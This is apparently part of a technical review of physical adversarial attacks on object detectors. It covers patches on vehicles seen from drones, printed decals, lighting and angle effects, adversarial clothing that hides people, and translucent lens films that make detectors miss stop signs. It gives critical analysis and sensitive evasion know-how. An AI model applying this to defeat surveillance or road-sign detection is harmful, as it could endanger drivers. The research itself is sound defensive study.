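The publications give different numbers of models presumably because RAND's report left out the COCO-only model, which scored zero on overhead pictures even without a patch. The difference at 100 feet may come from what each publication counted as success. Hartnett and colleagues looked for false boxes inside the patch and missing boxes around it, while Zhang and colleagues counted any disturbance of the box around the Jeep. But Hartnett and colleagues also wrote that the patch on the roof had no apparent effect on the predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the Jeep's box being split in two.

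Both accounts rely on example frames, and neither compares detection rates with and without the printed patch. But they agree that the patch did not hide the Jeep, because a detector that draws two boxes around the vehicle has still detected it.

### How few pixels a patch fills

Each pixel of an xView picture covers 0.3 metres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide spans 48 metres, about 40 times the width of the printed version. At that scale, the printed patch would fill only four pixels by four.

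How many pixels it filled in the drone footage depends on the lens. Suppose the camera had a horizontal angle of view of 84 degrees, the value that *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* uses to imitate a common camera drone. For a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the focal length in pixels is

$$f=\frac{1920/2}{\tan 42^\circ}\approx 1066$$

and an object of width $s$ directly below the drone at distance $d$ fills $fs/d$ pixels.

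| Height of drone | Width of a 4 ft patch | Pattern pixels blended into each image pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 27 ft | 160 pixels | 1 |
| 100 ft | 43 pixels | 14 |
| 400 ft | 11 pixels | 225 |

The last column is for the 160-pixel pattern. The drone would have had to descend to about 27 feet for that pattern to appear at the size the team computed it for. At 400 feet, almost all of its detail is gone. A narrower, 40-degree lens would raise the widths to 105 pixels at 100 feet and 26 pixels at 400 feet. These figures assume that the camera points straight down and that the detector receives the frame at full size. A slanted view makes the patch appear even smaller.

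A change in size can also stop a patch from working, even when little detail is lost. In a digital test on the xView model, Hartnett and colleagues shrank a working patch to 89.5% of its size, and its effect disappeared completely. Shrinking the background picture and leaving the patch alone had the same result. A 160-pixel patch shrunk this much is still 143 pixels wide and keeps nearly all its detail. A drone climbing from 100 to 112 feet would make the patch look smaller by the same amount.

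A better calculation may solve the second problem, but not the first. Athalye and Sutskever used expectation over transformation to make their picture of a cat work at many sizes. The attack software that Hartnett and colleagues used offers this option, but they turned it on for only one patch, the 160-pixel xView patch, varying its size from half to double the original. They saw no improvement.

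The range of sizes may explain why. Half to double the original size is 80 to 320 pixels, which corresponds to heights of 53 down to 13 feet with the 84-degree lens. Even with the 40-degree lens, the upper limit would be only 132 feet. Most of the footage came from 400 feet, where the patch would appear smaller than any of the sizes it was computed for, and no other patch was computed for varying sizes.

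### Where the football field comes from

Zhang and colleagues don't show a calculation for their football-field estimate, but the size of the digital patches gives a similar figure. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the 160-pixel patch would be 48 metres wide, almost exactly the width of an American football field, and the 320-pixel patch would be 96 metres, slightly more than the distance between the goal lines.

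If a four-foot patch stops working at 100 feet, as in the desert trial, the attacker needs one foot of patch for every 25 feet of distance. Zhang and colleagues compare their drone with an aircraft at 25,000 feet, for which the patch would have to be 1,000 feet wide. They also put the aircraft 250 kilometres from its target, where the same rule requires a patch ten kilometres wide.

The rule gives this absurd result because it assumes that the aircraft carries the same wide lens as the drone. From 250 kilometres, each pixel would cover more than 200 metres of ground, so the camera could not detect a truck. A real surveillance aircraft uses a much longer lens, which enlarges the patch and the truck by the same factor.

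The number of pixels on the vehicle is therefore a better guide than distance. A patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 27% of a 4.5-metre car's length in any picture taken from directly above. If the car is 150 pixels long, the patch is about 40 pixels wide. In a satellite picture at 0.3 metres per pixel, the car is 15 pixels long and the patch is only four pixels wide, too few to show a complicated pattern.

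This supports one of RAND's recommendations. If the Pentagon can't afford separate models for several scales, Zhang and colleagues advise it to invest in a single model that recognizes targets at the smallest possible size, which would force an attacker to build enormous patches. But small objects are hard to detect, and even the winning entry in the public xView contest reached an mAP of only 0.28.

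### What the trial left untested

The desert patches were poorly suited to hiding anything. Hartnett and colleagues used a method that Lee and Kolter published in 2019. Instead of lowering the objectness of real objects, it searches for the patch that increases the detector's total error:

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{class}}+\ell_{\text{box}}+\ell_{\text{objectness}}+\ell_{\text{proposal}}\big]$$

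The four terms measure errors in the labels, in the final boxes, in the objectness scores and in the regions that the first stage proposes. A false box on empty ground raises this total, as does a missed car, so the program has no particular reason to prefer hiding. The digital results show how much this matters. Each cell gives mAP first, then average recall:

| Model trained on | No patch | Random pattern, 320 pixels | Computed patch, 160 pixels | Computed patch, 320 pixels |
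|---|---|---|---|---|
| xView | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| COWC | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Humvee pictures | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.74 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

On the Humvee pictures, the large patch reduced mAP from 0.71 to 0.02, but recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The model still found nearly all the Humvees it had found before, and the patch mostly added false boxes. Zhang and colleagues write that the digital attacks brought detection rates close to zero on all three models, but they measured this by mAP, which is misleading for the Humvee model.

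The large COWC patch is the strongest evidence of real hiding, because recall fell to 0.01, compared with 0.38 for a random pattern of the same size. But some of that drop may be due to false boxes. The score counts only the 100 most confident boxes in each picture, so enough false ones can push correct ones off the list.

Hartnett and colleagues noted that fixing such a patch to the Jeep makes little sense for someone who wants to hide it, because the false boxes would still reveal its location. They put it there so they could film it against many backgrounds. The patches on the ground were a fairer test of hiding.

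The xView model was also a poor target because its mAP on unaltered pictures was 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for the basic model that the contest organizers released. Because the team looked for changes in the boxes, they could also have missed a weaker effect. For example, a patch that lowered the Jeep's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 would have left its box in place.

They acknowledge most of these limits. They had a small budget, trained each model for one to eight hours on a graphics card, and tried only one kind of attack. They do not claim that every physical attack would fail from above, but they conjecture that even far greater resources would not produce a patch that works under a wide range of conditions.

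### Cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues got a very different result in an earlier test, first released in 2021 and presented at a conference in 2022. They trained a YOLOv3 detector to find cars in the COWC pictures. For the attack, they photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They used 780 pictures of the street and 500 of the car park to compute patches for each place, pasting the patch onto the cars in them at roughly its real size.

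The roof patch measured 1,189 by 841 millimetres, smaller than RAND's largest. The team printed it on coated paper, put it on three cars and filmed them. They divided each car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it. A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and 0.25 means it removed three-quarters of the score.

| Parked car | From 40 m, side street | From 60 m, car park |
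|---|---|---|
| Grey, in sun | 0.251 | 0.509 |
| White, in sun | 0.285 | 0.746 |
| White, in shade | 0.197 | not tested |
| Blue, in shade | not tested | 0.208 |

On the street, the patches also worked on moving cars, with ratios of 0.343 for the grey car and 0.286 for the white one. Two cars were tested in both places under the same light, and the patches were much less effective on both when seen from 60 metres. This is consistent with cameras capturing less detail from higher up, but the patches, cameras and backgrounds also differed between the two places.

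A lower score doesn't always hide a car. Suppose a car scores 0.9 without a patch. At a ratio of 0.746 it scores 0.67, well above the threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used when they located the cars. At a ratio of 0.25 it scores about 0.23, which is below the threshold. The ratios are averages over a whole video, so the detector may still find a car with a low average in some frames.

Covering part of a car's roof can lower its score even if the pattern is random. On stored images, patches of random colours lowered the average score by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The printed patch lowered the white car's score in the car park by only 25%, so that result is no evidence that the computed pattern had any effect of its own. The street results are much stronger evidence, because the printed patches lowered scores by 66% to 80%, compared with 29% for the digital random patches.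 However, the team did not print a random patch for a direct comparison.

The patch's size in pixels can't fully explain why this test succeeded and RAND's failed. With the 84-degree camera assumed above, the long side of the roof patch would fill 32 pixels from 40 metres and 21 pixels from 60 metres. The calculated width of RAND's patch was 43 pixels at 100 feet and 11 pixels at 400 feet, so the drone must have passed through similar scales as it climbed and descended. Yet Hartnett and colleagues saw no effect at any height.

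### Patterns on the ground around the car

Du and colleagues also tested three printed strips laid on the ground around the car instead of a patch on its roof. Each strip was 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, and a driver could park inside the pattern. On stored images of the street, the strips lowered scores by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch. When printed, however, the strips worked less well than the roof patch. Their ratio was 0.429 for the grey car and 0.748 for the white one, compared with 0.251 and 0.285 for the roof patch under the same conditions.

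Woo and Lee reran the digital part in 2026 and again found the strips more effective than the roof patch, with reductions of 86% and 73%. Using only the two side strips gave 67%. They suggest that strips on the ground work by changing the car's surroundings, so small errors in placement or changes of viewpoint spoil the effect, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. That is plausible, but their work adds no new physical evidence. All of their physical ratios match those of Du and colleagues to the third decimal, the frame totals of 5,225 and 2,126 are the same, and the table cites the earlier paper.

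It is still unclear whether an attacker gains from preparing a patch for bad weather. Both teams trained some patches with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of brightness, and both concluded that this didn't help. Woo and Lee's digital results support that conclusion when measured by the average fall in objectness, but suggest the opposite when measured by mAP. The weather-trained patches lowered mAP more in all three layouts, both on clear pictures and on pictures with simulated weather. For the roof patch on clear pictures, mAP fell from 56.2 to 4.1 with weather training and to 6.0 without it.

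Other researchers have attacked detectors that look for aircraft. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes a method for making printable patches that hide aircraft. In *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) moved the pattern from the target to the area around it, because maps of what influences the detectors showed that they rely heavily on surroundings. The researchers report that these patterns transfer well between aerial detectors. Placing a pattern around the target seems better suited to parked aircraft than to cars, since an aircraft may stay in one place for days.

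### One decal for every vehicle

Du and colleagues computed their patches for one street and one car park. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026) attempts the harder task of making a single printed decal work on different vehicles from different heights and angles. The team computed the decal in a simulated city using seven vehicles and tested it on three others, a box truck and two pickups. The simulated camera flew 19 to 63 metres up and looked down at angles up to 70 degrees from the vertical.

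They built the physical limits into the calculation. The decal was two metres square, small enough for a flat panel on a vehicle. The program could use only colours that the team had measured on a chart from their own printer, and it had to stay close to an ordinary cargo marking. It also blurred away detail that the camera couldn't record. For a pattern $R$ pixels wide on a decal $s$ metres wide, with $g$ metres of ground per image pixel, the number of pattern pixels along each image pixel is

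$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

With $R=256$, $s=2$ and $g=0.056$, the formula gives about 7, so the camera averages out any texture finer than that. For RAND's 160-pixel patch at 400 feet, it gives 15.

The control was the original cargo marking at the same size. The table gives the share of vehicles that each detector found in the clean picture but missed when the decal or the marking was added.

| Detector | Computed decal | Ordinary marking |
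|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (parameters known) | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |

Most of the small effect came from having any marking at all. The limit to printable colours does not explain why the effect was small, because a decal with an unrestricted range of colours gained at most 2.6 percentage points over the marking on any detector.

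The decal did better against segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture instead of drawing boxes. Against one called SegFormer-B0, whose parameters the team also had, its success in near-vertical views fell steeply with height:

| Height | Success against SegFormer-B0 |
|---|---|
| 19 to 30 m | 69% |
| 30 to 40 m | 18% |
| 40 to 50 m | 7% |
| 50 to 63 m | 4% |

The ordinary marking had almost no effect on this model at any height, so the decline is specific to the computed pattern. This is the best measurement of how height weakens a patch, although it comes from a simulator, not a detector.

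Another experiment on the same model measured what an attacker gains from knowing the exact view. The team took 24 pictures and computed a separate patch for each one. All 24 patches succeeded, even with the limits on colour and detail. The general decal succeeded in 42% of the same pictures, and a general patch with no such limits in 58%. Requiring a patch to work on every vehicle from every position therefore lowered the success rate more than requiring it to be printable.

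For the physical test, the team put small printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that made them look like full-sized vehicles seen from a drone. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of pictures within the simulated range of heights, with and without the decal. With no successes in $n$ trials, the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

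$$1-0.05^{1/n}=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 13\%$$

The simulated rate for near-vertical views was 12%, just inside that limit. At that rate, 21 independent failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time, and the pictures came from only seven camera positions, which weakens the test further. The test therefore gives no sign that the printed decal works, but it can't rule out that the decal works as well in print as in simulation. The decal did succeed once, at a distance equivalent to less than 19 metres, where it lowered the vehicle's score from 0.57 to 0.36. The team cites Woo and Lee as independent support for a gap between digital and physical results, but the physical figures they cite come from Du and colleagues.

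### Why the results differ

| Physical test | Height | Patch | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | mostly 122 m, some lower | up to 1.2 by 1.2 m | Faster R-CNN | no frame in which it worked as intended |
| Du and colleagues | 40 and 60 m | roof patch, 1.2 by 0.8 m | YOLOv3 | average score down by 25% to 80% |
| *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals* | equivalent to 21 to 49 m | decal on a model vehicle | RetinaNet | 0 of 21 vehicles hidden |

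Du and colleagues computed their pattern specifically to lower the scores of cars, at the size it would have on a roof, using pictures of the same place from the same height. Hartnett and colleagues did none of this, which is enough to explain their failure. Their result is good evidence that an attacker can't take a pattern designed for satellite images, print it at a convenient size and expect it to work, but it doesn't show that every aerial patch must fail.

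The decal team also targeted vehicles and used a realistic size, but they didn't assume they knew the exact scene, and their decal had almost no effect on detectors even in simulation. This suggests that knowing the view matters most. The comparison can't prove it, because the studies used different detectors and measures of success, and the decal had to resemble a cargo marking. Du and colleagues' results count a 25% fall in confidence as an effect, but the decal team counted a success only when the detector lost the vehicle. All three tests used detectors without special defences. *ARMOR*, the aerial defence study of August 2026, covers those defences.

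Some attackers would know the camera's view. A rooftop security camera stays where it is, and someone who parks below it every day can photograph the street from a similar height. RAND's attacker, who is hiding from military aircraft, doesn't know the view. Nobody in these three tests filmed a patch from higher than 122 metres, so the case against patches at 25,000 feet is based on calculation. A high-flying aircraft with a long enough lens could record a roof patch as sharply as the tenth-floor camera did, but the attacker would have to compute the pattern without knowing which lens the aircraft carried.

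## Whether it survives printing, light, angle and movement at ground level

A camera at street level is usually close enough to record a patch in some detail, so the main obstacle to hiding from aircraft doesn't apply. But the printer, the local light, the lens, the sensor and the camera's software each degrade the pattern before it reaches the detector.

### Ink and paper

Screens emit light and inks absorb it, so a printer can't reproduce the most saturated colours a program might generate. The non-printability score penalises patterns that use them. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found this score hard to balance against the rest of the objective. They replaced it with a formula, fitted to printed samples, that predicts how each digital colour will look in print.

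Printing is probably one of the smaller reasons these attacks lose strength in the real world. Restricting a patch to printable colours seems to weaken it little. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) varied the weight of the non-printability score from zero to five times its usual value, and the attack's success hardly changed. Those patches were never printed, so the test shows only that an attack can work with a limited palette. The aerial decal also gained little from a free choice of colours, and RAND's printed patches still disturbed the detector in close-up phone pictures.

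### Light

How a printed pattern's colours appear in a photograph depends on the light on the pattern. Suppose two neighbouring colours have brightness values of 150 and 220 on a scale that ends at 255. In half the light they become 75 and 110, which a detector can still tell apart. In 1.8 times the light they would be 270 and 396, but the camera records both as 255 and the boundary between them disappears. Glare on glossy paper can do the same.

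In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested how lighting affects a patch printed on ordinary paper. They placed it in an indoor scene with a cup, a bottle, a tennis racket and a few other objects, and filmed it with a webcam at a fixed exposure while they changed the light. Dimming the room made little difference, but when the picture became overexposed, YOLOv3 detected objects as well as it did without a patch. The same patch pasted into a photograph worked at every brightness they tried.

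Coloured light produced the study's headline figure, a discrepancy of up to 64% between the physical and digital results. Schack and colleagues lit the scene with a coloured lamp, then tried to reproduce the effect by editing an ordinary photograph. They used a small neural network, trained on 23 pictures, to find the closest match in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The detector's mAP was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the edited photograph, so the patch weakened detection far more in the digital version.

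That figure comes from one lighting condition, and the network imitated the lamp poorly, so 64% is nearer to a worst case than to a typical loss. The patch was also made with the method used for RAND's desert patches. That method tends to add false boxes, so a low mAP doesn't mean that objects vanished. The experiment is better evidence that ordinary image edits don't reproduce the effect of coloured light on a printed pattern. The printed patch failed under blue to violet light, but similar changes of hue in a photograph barely affected the digital patch.

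An older study measured the effect of light on a much larger scale. In 2023, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, took 14,651 road signs from street photographs and estimated the tilt and lighting of each, so that a program could paste in a patch as it would have looked on that sign. For the lighting, each pixel value $P$ of the patch, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes

$$P'=\alpha P+\beta$$

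Here $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel brightness, and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. On a shaded sign, the two percentiles might be 0.1 and 0.4, so a patch that runs from black to white would keep only 30% of its contrast. The team chose this method after photographing 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and comparing several ways of rendering the patch.

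The attacker in their tests knew the detector's parameters and used one patch design for all signs of the same type. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. YOLOF is a one-stage detector, and DINO is a transformer.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 19% | 14% |
| One, 25 by 25 cm | 15% | 34% | 32% |
| One, 25 by 51 cm | 22% | 43% | 35% |
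| Two, 25 by 51 cm each | 50% | 73% | 63% |

The smallest patch added only 11 to 18 percentage points. The largest pair did much better, but it would cover 37% of a stop sign 91 centimetres wide. Because the comparison is with bare signs, some of the pair's effect must come from hiding the sign's face.

Without the lighting step, the attack's measured success rate would have been 23 points higher on YOLOF and 14 points higher on Faster R-CNN. Hingun and colleagues also ran a type of test common in earlier research, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign into random scenes. On a simpler set of 11 sign types, the smallest patch succeeded on 57% to 89% of the drawings but only 28% to 39% of the realistic signs.

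A determined attacker might get better results than those in the table, because the team computed each patch from only five pictures. But real stickers could do worse, because the program inserted the patches digitally, without printing errors or camera noise.

### Angle and distance

A flat patch turned away from the camera by an angle $\theta$ keeps $\cos\theta$ of its apparent width, which is 71% at 45 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. Turning squeezes the pattern in only one direction, so it doesn't match the original at any size.

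Turning a patch even moderately can weaken its effect. When Schack and colleagues stuck a patch seven centimetres wide on a picture of a person, YOLOv5's confidence score for the person fell from 0.70 to 0.19. They then turned the patch by 30 degrees in six directions. In five of them, the score rose to between 0.37 and 0.52, enough for a detector with a threshold of 0.25 to report the person again.

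Yuan and Zhang built AdvScene to map the viewpoints from which a fixed patch works. They photograph an object from many sides, build a 3D model of the scene, compute a patch for one of the views, attach it to the object in the model and render the result from new positions. To check the renderings, they printed patches and stuck them on seven real objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took about 300 pictures of each. In this check, the patches were meant to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label, so the success rates don't carry over directly to hiding objects.

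| Distance | Angle from the front | Printed patch | AdvScene model | Patch pasted on flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2% | 0% | 60% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 61% | 64% | 44% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49% | 53% | 47% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 25% | 42% | 14% |
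| over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20% | 35% | 8% |

The last column imitates the usual digital test, which reshapes the patch and pastes it over the picture. Close up and at a steep angle, the pasted patch succeeded 60% of the time, while the printed patch almost never worked. But the printed patch did best at steep angles between one and three metres away, which foreshortening can't explain. Perhaps different objects were most common in different rows.

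Yuan and Zhang report that their model agrees with the physical tests to 99.3%. That figure comes from comparing only the overall success rates, 46.0% and 45.3%, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Row by row, the model is off by 6 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 17 points beyond three metres. The flat paste is off by 19 points on average, about three times the model's average error.

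They also used the model for hiding attacks on two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, without printing anything. The patches again worked best near the view they were computed for. For road signs in driving footage, the effect depended on which way the camera moved. A car passes a sign on one side, so the sign appears at a steeper angle only when the camera moves in one direction.

Hingun and colleagues concluded that light matters more than geometry, whereas Yuan and Zhang emphasise geometry. The two results are compatible. Hingun's team tested how much it matters to render a sign's tilt accurately, using signs photographed from the road. Yuan and Zhang moved the camera far from the original view and didn't vary the light.

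### Movement and the camera

If an object moves across the view while the shutter is open, its image smears. For speed $v$, exposure time $t$, distance $d$ and a focal length of $f$ pixels, the smear is

$$b=\frac{f\,v\,t}{d}$$

pixels long. Take the wide lens from the drone calculation, with $f\approx1066$, and a person walking past at 1.4 metres per second, five metres away. At an indoor exposure of 1/50 second the smear is six pixels. In bright sun, at 1/500 second, it is less than one.

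A six-pixel smear damages a coarse pattern less than a fine one. Bagley and colleagues deliberately used coarse patterns for the patches they published in November 2025. Their program groups the pixels into clusters, gives each cluster a single colour, and redraws the clusters at every step of the calculation. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters were ineffective, so a square patch seems to need roughly 32 areas of colour along each side. On a board 40 centimetres wide, each area would be 1.25 centimetres wide. From five metres away, it would be less than three pixels wide in the image, and a six-pixel smear would blend it with its neighbours.

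Many detectors also shrink the picture before they analyse it. If a frame is reduced from 1,920 to 416 pixels wide, the whole board is only 18 pixels wide at five metres. The holder would have to stand within about three metres of this camera for the board to be at least 32 pixels wide. This estimate is rough, and a lens with a narrower field of view would extend the range.

Bagley and colleagues displayed their patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. This let them swap patterns without moving anything, but it didn't test the effects of printing. They filmed from two to nine metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. At most positions, the clustered patches lowered YOLOv2's score more than Thys and colleagues' patch did. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but their effect varied widely between neighbouring positions.

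It is less clear that the clusters caused the improvement. In digital tests, the two clustered patches cut average precision to 22% and 16%, compared with 25% for the original patch. When Bagley and colleagues recomputed the original patch without its printability term, it cut average precision only to 45%. That 20-point gap between two versions of one method is larger than the clusters' advantage, so some of the advantage may be luck. In trials with real people who moved and turned, both kinds of patch failed in most positions.

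The camera processes a picture before the detector receives it. The sensor adds noise, and an *image signal processor* turns the raw measurements into a viewable picture by correcting colours and reducing noise. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes these processors as proprietary hardware whose workings the user doesn't know. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), patterns fooled a classifier behind one particular camera processor more than 90% of the time, but did not fool the same classifier behind others. An attacker who doesn't know the camera may therefore lose some of the effect, even with full knowledge of the detector. According to *ISPCloak* (2026), some newer patch methods simulate this processing while they compute the pattern. Many cameras also compress the processed footage, which removes more of the fine detail.

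### Patterns worn by people

Clothing creases, stretches and turns with its wearer. *VFACamou* (2026) observes that most physical attacks were designed for rigid objects and so work poorly on people.

Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium printed the first pattern for hiding people on a board about 40 centimetres square, so it did not crease. A person held the board in front of their body. The researchers reported that it worked well on film if the person kept it in the right place, but they gave no success rate.

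When Xu and colleagues printed the same pattern on a T-shirt, it hid the moving wearer only 18% of the time. Their own shirt took creases into account. They printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filmed someone moving in it, and used the corners of the squares to track how the cloth deformed. A *thin plate spline*, a formula for smooth bending, then describes how far each point $p=(\phi,\psi)$ of the pattern shifts in a given direction:

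$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(\lVert \hat p_i-p\rVert),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The first three terms move, stretch or slant the cloth as a whole. The sum adds local bends around the $n$ tracked corners $\hat p_i$. Xu and colleagues included these deformations among the random transformations, and their shirt succeeded in 74% of digital tests and 57% of physical ones.

Wu and colleagues also simulated crumpled fabric for their "invisibility cloak", a pattern that covers the torso and leaves the face, hands and legs visible. In digital tests, a patch computed on YOLOv2 cut that detector's average precision from 64% to 11%, and YOLOv3's from 82% to 18%. A plain grey patch lowered them to 48% and 66%. The team then tested posters and clothes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, reports that the shirts fooled many detectors of the time.

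The first four rows of this table are now history, since they concern a detector that few new systems would use.

| Pattern | Detector | Success on stored or rendered images | Success when filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven board, 2019 | YOLOv2 | 74% | no rate given |
| The same pattern on a T-shirt, 2019 | YOLOv2 | not applicable | 18% |
| T-shirt with simulated creases, 2019 | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
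| 3D cloak, 2020 | YOLOv2 | 87% | up to 100% standing, 77% moving |
| Shirt and trousers, 2025 | Faster R-CNN | average precision near 0 | 96% |
| Tiled camouflage suit, 2026 | YOLOv5 (rendered images) | 97.5% | over 90% at most angles |

The fourth row comes from *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which describes patches printed on real clothes. The "up to" in that row marks the best result, so the drop from 100% to 77% is only a rough measure of how much movement weakens the attack.

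*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) retested older patterns on computer-rendered people. Against YOLOv5, the KU Leuven patch succeeded 12.6% of the time, no better than random camouflage at 12.8%. Repeating the patch over the whole shirt and trousers raised its success rate to 62%, and the same change raised a 2022 texture's rate from 39% to 97%. Random camouflage also covered the full outfit, so coverage alone doesn't explain the gain. The old patterns still disrupt a newer detector if enough of them is visible to the camera.

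Wang and colleagues' own clothing combines 76 small tiles, and the program optimises both the tiles and their arrangement. A version computed on YOLOv8 also hid 63% of rendered wearers from YOLO26, one of the newest detectors. Their figures by distance are more revealing after subtracting what random camouflage achieves:

| Distance | Random camouflage | KU Leuven patch | Tiled clothing | Tiled minus random |
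|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 17% | 1% | 96% | 79 points |
| 4.5 m | 24% | 6% | 94% | 70 points |
| 6 m | 30% | 14% | 93% | 63 points |
| 7.5 m | 30% | 22% | 72% | 42 points |
| 9 m | 32% | 28% | 61% | 29 points |

The detector misses more people of every kind as they appear smaller, which is the only reason the KU Leuven patch seems to improve with distance. The tiled clothing still hides most wearers at nine metres, but by that distance the pattern itself accounts for less than half of these successes. The team shrank every picture to 416 pixels square, so with sharper pictures the same effects would appear farther away.

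Outdoor filmed tests can show the opposite trend. Huang and colleagues filmed a person wearing their adversarial clothing at distances of 5 to 30 metres. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR detected the person fairly reliably at close range but failed further out. In good light, both detected a person in normal clothes throughout their usual range. Distance weakens the pattern, but it also lowers the detector's confidence that a person is there, so the pattern has to reduce that confidence by less to prevent a detection. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the detector and on how much detail the pattern needs.

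The strongest filmed results come from clothing that covers most of the body. For *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed a shirt and trousers with an adversarial pattern at Tsinghua University and filmed two people turning on the spot four metres from the camera. The detector Faster R-CNN, without special defences, missed them in 96% of frames. Against most versions of the detector, the clothes worked least well from the side, probably because less of the pattern shows. The team counted only detections with a confidence above 0.5, so a system with a lower threshold would have found the wearers more often. They also knew the parameters of the detector, which is an old model.

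### What better computation has recovered

Creases and poor fit now weaken an attack much less than they did in 2019. Because the same shirt sits differently on different bodies, Zhang, Hu and colleagues shifted the texture at random during the calculation, which made it more tolerant of misplacement. Printing the pattern all over the clothes also removes the need to hold a board in exactly the right place.

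Expectation over transformation works for changes of view if it uses the right transformations. In Yuan and Zhang's rendered tests on classifiers, patches computed without it almost never worked away from the original view. Computing them with random changes of perspective, rotation and size considerably widened the range over which they worked, but larger changes brought no consistent gain. Blur, noise and compression alone left success close to zero at most positions. These patches were computed from a single view, so an attacker with many photographs of the site should do better.

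Changes in light have been harder to overcome. Hingun and colleagues added random colour changes and noise to the calculation, but the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed stayed between 15% and 16%. No choice of colours can restore contrast lost to overexposure.

The attacker's main weakness is still that they can't control how the camera sees the pattern. If a security camera is three metres up and the pattern is worn at a height of 1.3 metres, the camera looks down at it at about 10 degrees when the wearer is ten metres away along the floor. The angle reaches 30 degrees at 2.9 metres and 60 degrees at one metre. Wang and colleagues' rendered tests stopped at 30 degrees, where their clothing still succeeded 89% of the time. By that angle, the success rate of a camouflage suit from 2023 had fallen from 47% at 5 degrees to 15%, slightly below that of random camouflage. Anyone who walks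 the length of a corridor towards such a camera passes through all of these angles, after first crossing the longer distances at which the pattern helps least.

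## Whether the attacker can reach the sensors

A pattern has no effect until a camera films it, so the attacker also needs a way to get it into the picture. RAND counts the lack of a practical route among the main obstacles. Published attacks use five routes:

| Route | What the attacker must reach | Who might notice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the object | the object | anyone nearby | until it wears out or someone removes it |
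| Pattern beside the object | the ground or wall around it | anyone nearby | until the pattern or the object moves |
| Light projected onto the object | a spot with a clear view of it | anyone who looks while the projector is on | as long as the projector runs |
| Film on the lens | the camera | whoever checks the lens or the footage | until someone cleans or replaces the lens |
| Changed data | the computers or the link between them | whoever monitors the network | until someone finds the intrusion |

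Putting a pattern on the object suits people who are hiding themselves or their own property. They can choose their shirts, wrap their cars, and fold up an umbrella like FlyTrap's when they don't need it. Someone who wants to hide a stop sign has to tamper with public property. Each pattern also hides only the object it is on, so ten trucks need ten roof patches. One film on the camera lens could affect all ten, but the attacker then has to get access to the defender's camera.

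### A film on the camera lens

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2021), of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, describe such a film in *The Translucent Patch*. They wanted a detector to miss stop signs but still find everything else. Nobody can line up a pattern on a lens to the exact pixel, so their film carries eight blurry, coloured ovals. A program adjusts the position, size, slant and colour of each one. To predict the result, it mixes the oval's colour $\gamma$ with the pixel $x$ behind it:

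$$x'=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\gamma$$

Here $\alpha$ is the oval's opacity, which the team capped at 0.4. At that opacity, a pixel of brightness 100 behind the centre of an oval of brightness 200 becomes 140.

In digital tests, the film lowered YOLOv5's average precision for stop signs from 95.2% to 52.7%. For the physical test, the team printed the film, stuck it on a webcam and pointed the webcam at a computer screen showing driving videos. The table gives the share of objects that the detector missed with a film, out of those it had found without one.

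| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed ovals | 42% | 22% |
| Random ovals | 21% | 19% |
| Plain red | 93% | 83% |
| Plain cyan | 99% | 82% |

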